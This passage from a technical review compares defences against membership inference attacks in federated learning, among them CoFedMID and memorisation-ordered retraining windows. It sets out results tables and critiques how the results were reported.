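*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer most directly. It ran seven trajectory attacks against each of six defences, three designed for ordinary training and three common in federated learning. Ten clients trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 for 100 rounds, with classes spread evenly. Two clients used the defence and the other eight trained normally.

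The six existing defences work as follows:

- **Gradient sparsification** sets the smallest entries of an update to zero.
- **Gradient noise** adds normal noise to an update without clipping it first.
- **DP-SGD** clips and adds noise, but with a noise multiplier of only 0.05 to 0.2, too little for a useful guarantee.
- **Mixup** trains on blends of two images and their labels, so the model rarely sees an original image with its exact label.
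- **RelaxLoss** sets a target for the training loss. When the loss falls below it, the method pushes the loss back up or flattens the probabilities of the wrong classes.
- **HAMP** replaces the true labels with less certain ones and penalises confident predictions. It normally masks the finished model's outputs too, but the researchers left that step out.

They also tested their own method, CoFedMID, in which the defended clients cooperate. The second-to-last column of the table uses whichever of the seven attacks found the most members against each defence.

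| Defence | AUC, FedMIA-II | AUC, SeqMIA | Members FedMIA-II found at a 0.1% false positive rate | Members the best attack found at that rate | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.89 | 12.4% | 12.4% | (46%) |
| Gradient sparsification | 0.86 | 0.94 | 20.1% | 20.1% | −1 point |
| Gradient noise | 0.83 | 0.90 | 13.7% | 14.7% | +1 point |
| RelaxLoss | 0.83 | 0.65 | 10.8% | 14.5% | −1 point |
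| Mixup | 0.65 | 0.50 | 16.7% | 16.7% | −1 point |
| HAMP | 0.62 | 0.55 | 21.1% | 21.1% | −3 points |
| DP-SGD | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.3% | 15.6% | −1 point |
| CoFedMID | 0.57 | 0.54 | 3.1% | 3.1% | −1 point |

FedMIA-II compares the direction of the target client's updates with those of other clients. SeqMIA feeds a sequence of loss, confidence and entropy values from the client's models into a recurrent neural network, which can learn whatever pattern separates members from non-members. This may be why SeqMIA still reached 0.81 against DP-SGD, while FedMIA-II performed close to random guessing.

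Several of the older defences seem to carry over at least partly when measured by AUC, but none does at a low false positive rate. At that rate, the best attack against each of the six defences found more members than the best attack with no defence. Some of these differences are within the spread between runs, notably for gradient sparsification, but HAMP's is well outside it. HAMP lowered FedMIA-II's AUC by 0.20 but raised the share of members found from 12.4% to 21.1%. It made most members harder to recognise but made a minority easier to recognise.

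Bai and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.55 for HAMP, second only to CoFedMID. However, its seven values average 0.60, which puts it behind DP-SGD at 0.57 and Mixup at 0.58.

The Mixup result is also odd. With the reported blending parameter, about 95% of blends would be at least 99% one image, so Mixup should have changed very little. Yet when all ten clients used it, test accuracy fell by 21 points. The experiments may have used a different setting from the one described.

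Even when every client used the same defence, whether DP-SGD, Mixup or HAMP, SeqMIA was more successful than with no defence. Its AUC was 0.98 or 0.99, and it found between 25% and 60% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Test accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points. With CoFedMID, SeqMIA's AUC was 0.69, it found 0.6% of members, and accuracy fell by 4 points.

Without a defence, these models reached only 46% accuracy on CIFAR-100, far below what the same kind of network reaches in ordinary training. A defence that lowers accuracy by one point here might lower it more in a better model. The attacks could also have been stronger. They used ten snapshots, one from every tenth round, whereas Zhu and colleagues combined 300 rounds when they introduced FedMIA.

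### How a defence can make a client's records stand out

When only some clients use a defence, non-members include both records that belong to nobody in the federation and records that belong to clients who train without the defence. Bai and colleagues found that a defence could make a client's members look like records from outside the federation while making them easier to tell apart from the undefended clients' records.

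Suppose records from outside the federation have an average loss of 1.3, and one client's defence keeps the average loss on its own records at 1.2, so an attacker can barely tell the two groups apart. The undefended clients fit their records closely, and the shared model retains some of that fit, so their records might have an average loss of 0.4. If the attacker knows that a record came from someone in the federation, a high loss suggests that it came from the defended client.

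This matters most for source inference, where the attacker already knows that the record was in the joint training data. It also affects how to read the table above, because nine tenths of the non-members in the tests belonged to other clients. The figures therefore mostly measure how well an attacker can tell one client's records from another's. A defence could do better against an attacker who only wants to know whether a person's record was in the federation at all.

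### Using each record less often

Training on each record in fewer passes has now worked as a defence in two pipelines. Developers can use it where repeated training makes a record easier to identify.

Shang and colleagues did this for networks pruned in five rounds. They rank the records in each class by memorisation score. To estimate the scores with little computation, they split the training data into four or five parts and train a model on each. For each record, they then compare the confidence of the model that trained on it with the average confidence of the other models. Each retraining pass uses only the records in a window of the ranking, which slides forward a little before the next pass.

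On CIFAR-10, the narrowest window held 500 images per class and moved 50 places at a time, so an image could appear in at most 10 of the 21 passes in a round. The window would stop after about 1,500 of the 2,250 images in each class, leaving the last third out of retraining. The table gives the share of members that LiRA found at a 1% false positive rate, followed by test accuracy. The attacker applied the same defence to the shadow models.

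| Retraining method | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121, CIFAR-100 | Fully connected, check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping and weight decay only | 14.0%; 90.5% | 51.4%; 63.9% | 48.3%; 65.1% |
| Window, most memorable records first | 7.1%; 87.8% | 22.6%; 56.0% | 26.7%; 62.9% |
| Window, least memorable records first | 2.3%; 85.8% | 16.0%; 59.1% | 20.0%; 64.3% |
| Window, most memorable first, with heavier weight decay on those records | 1.2%; 80.4% | 2.7%; 53.1% | 6.9%; 62.4% |

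Retraining that started with the least memorable records leaked less in all three cases, probably because it never reached the most memorable ones. On the check-ins, this order cut the share of members found by more than half and lowered accuracy by less than a point, but the image networks lost more accuracy. The original training still used every record, so the window limits only the leakage that retraining adds.

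CoFedMID applies the same idea to classes instead of individual records. It has three modules:

1. **Class-guided partition.** In each round, a coordinator gives each defended client a set of classes, and the client trains only on its records from those classes. On CIFAR-100, the set shrinks from 50 classes in the first round to 20 in the last.
2. **Utility-aware compensation.** From round 10, each client brings back some of the records it left out. It sorts its data into ten groups by loss and learns which group helps most on held-out records. A penalty keeps the model from becoming too confident about the records it brings back.
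3. **Aggregation-neutral perturbation.** The clients add noise to the last layers of their models, chosen so that it cancels when the server averages them.

The coordinator tries to cover all the classes with as little overlap between clients as possible. For $d$ clients with $m$ of $N$ classes each, some pair must share at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{dm^2 - Nm}{N(d-1)} \right\rceil$$

classes. Two clients with 50 classes each can divide CIFAR-100 with no overlap, but among five such clients some pair must share at least 19. With only two clients, full coverage lasts for a single round. By the end they cover at most 40 classes between them, and the model depends on the other eight clients for the rest.

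Most of the protection comes from the partition. With half the clients defended, the partition alone reduced the share of members that FedMIA-II found from 12.4% to 0.14% and lowered test accuracy by 4 points. Adding compensation recovered 2 of those points but raised the share found to 0.23%. Adding the noise left accuracy unchanged and lowered SeqMIA's AUC from 0.64 to 0.59, but raised FedMIA-II's share to 0.48%. Local training took about 1.4 times as long with the defence.

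### Attacking the coalition

Bai and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows which clients are cooperating. This attacker combines those clients' models, which cancels the noise, and looks for members of their combined data. Bai and colleagues conclude that CoFedMID is robust, and the AUCs support this conclusion. FedMIA-II's AUC fell from 0.68 without a defence to 0.56 with two defended clients.

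At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same attack identified 1.5% of members without a defence and 5.5% with it, so the defence made this attack more successful, although the absolute risk is still low. FedMIA-II identified 3.1% when applied to the defended clients separately.

The noise may be easier to remove than this test assumes. As described, each client adds the same random number to every weight it perturbs. A server that knew this could try to estimate the number from the average shift across those weights and subtract it, without combining the clients' models. Secure aggregation leaves no such pattern because it gives each weight its own large mask.

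The clients in a coalition also have to trust each other and the coordinator. Bai and colleagues have in mind coalitions like one person's phone and tablet, or several hospitals under the same administration. The coordinator sees no private records or weights, but it learns how much data each client has and assigns the noise, so it could help a curious server remove the noise. In a coalition of two, each client can work out the other's noise from its own, because the two must cancel. The tests covered only attackers who follow the protocol. The partition needs labelled classes, so it doesn't directly apply to a language model trained on plain text.
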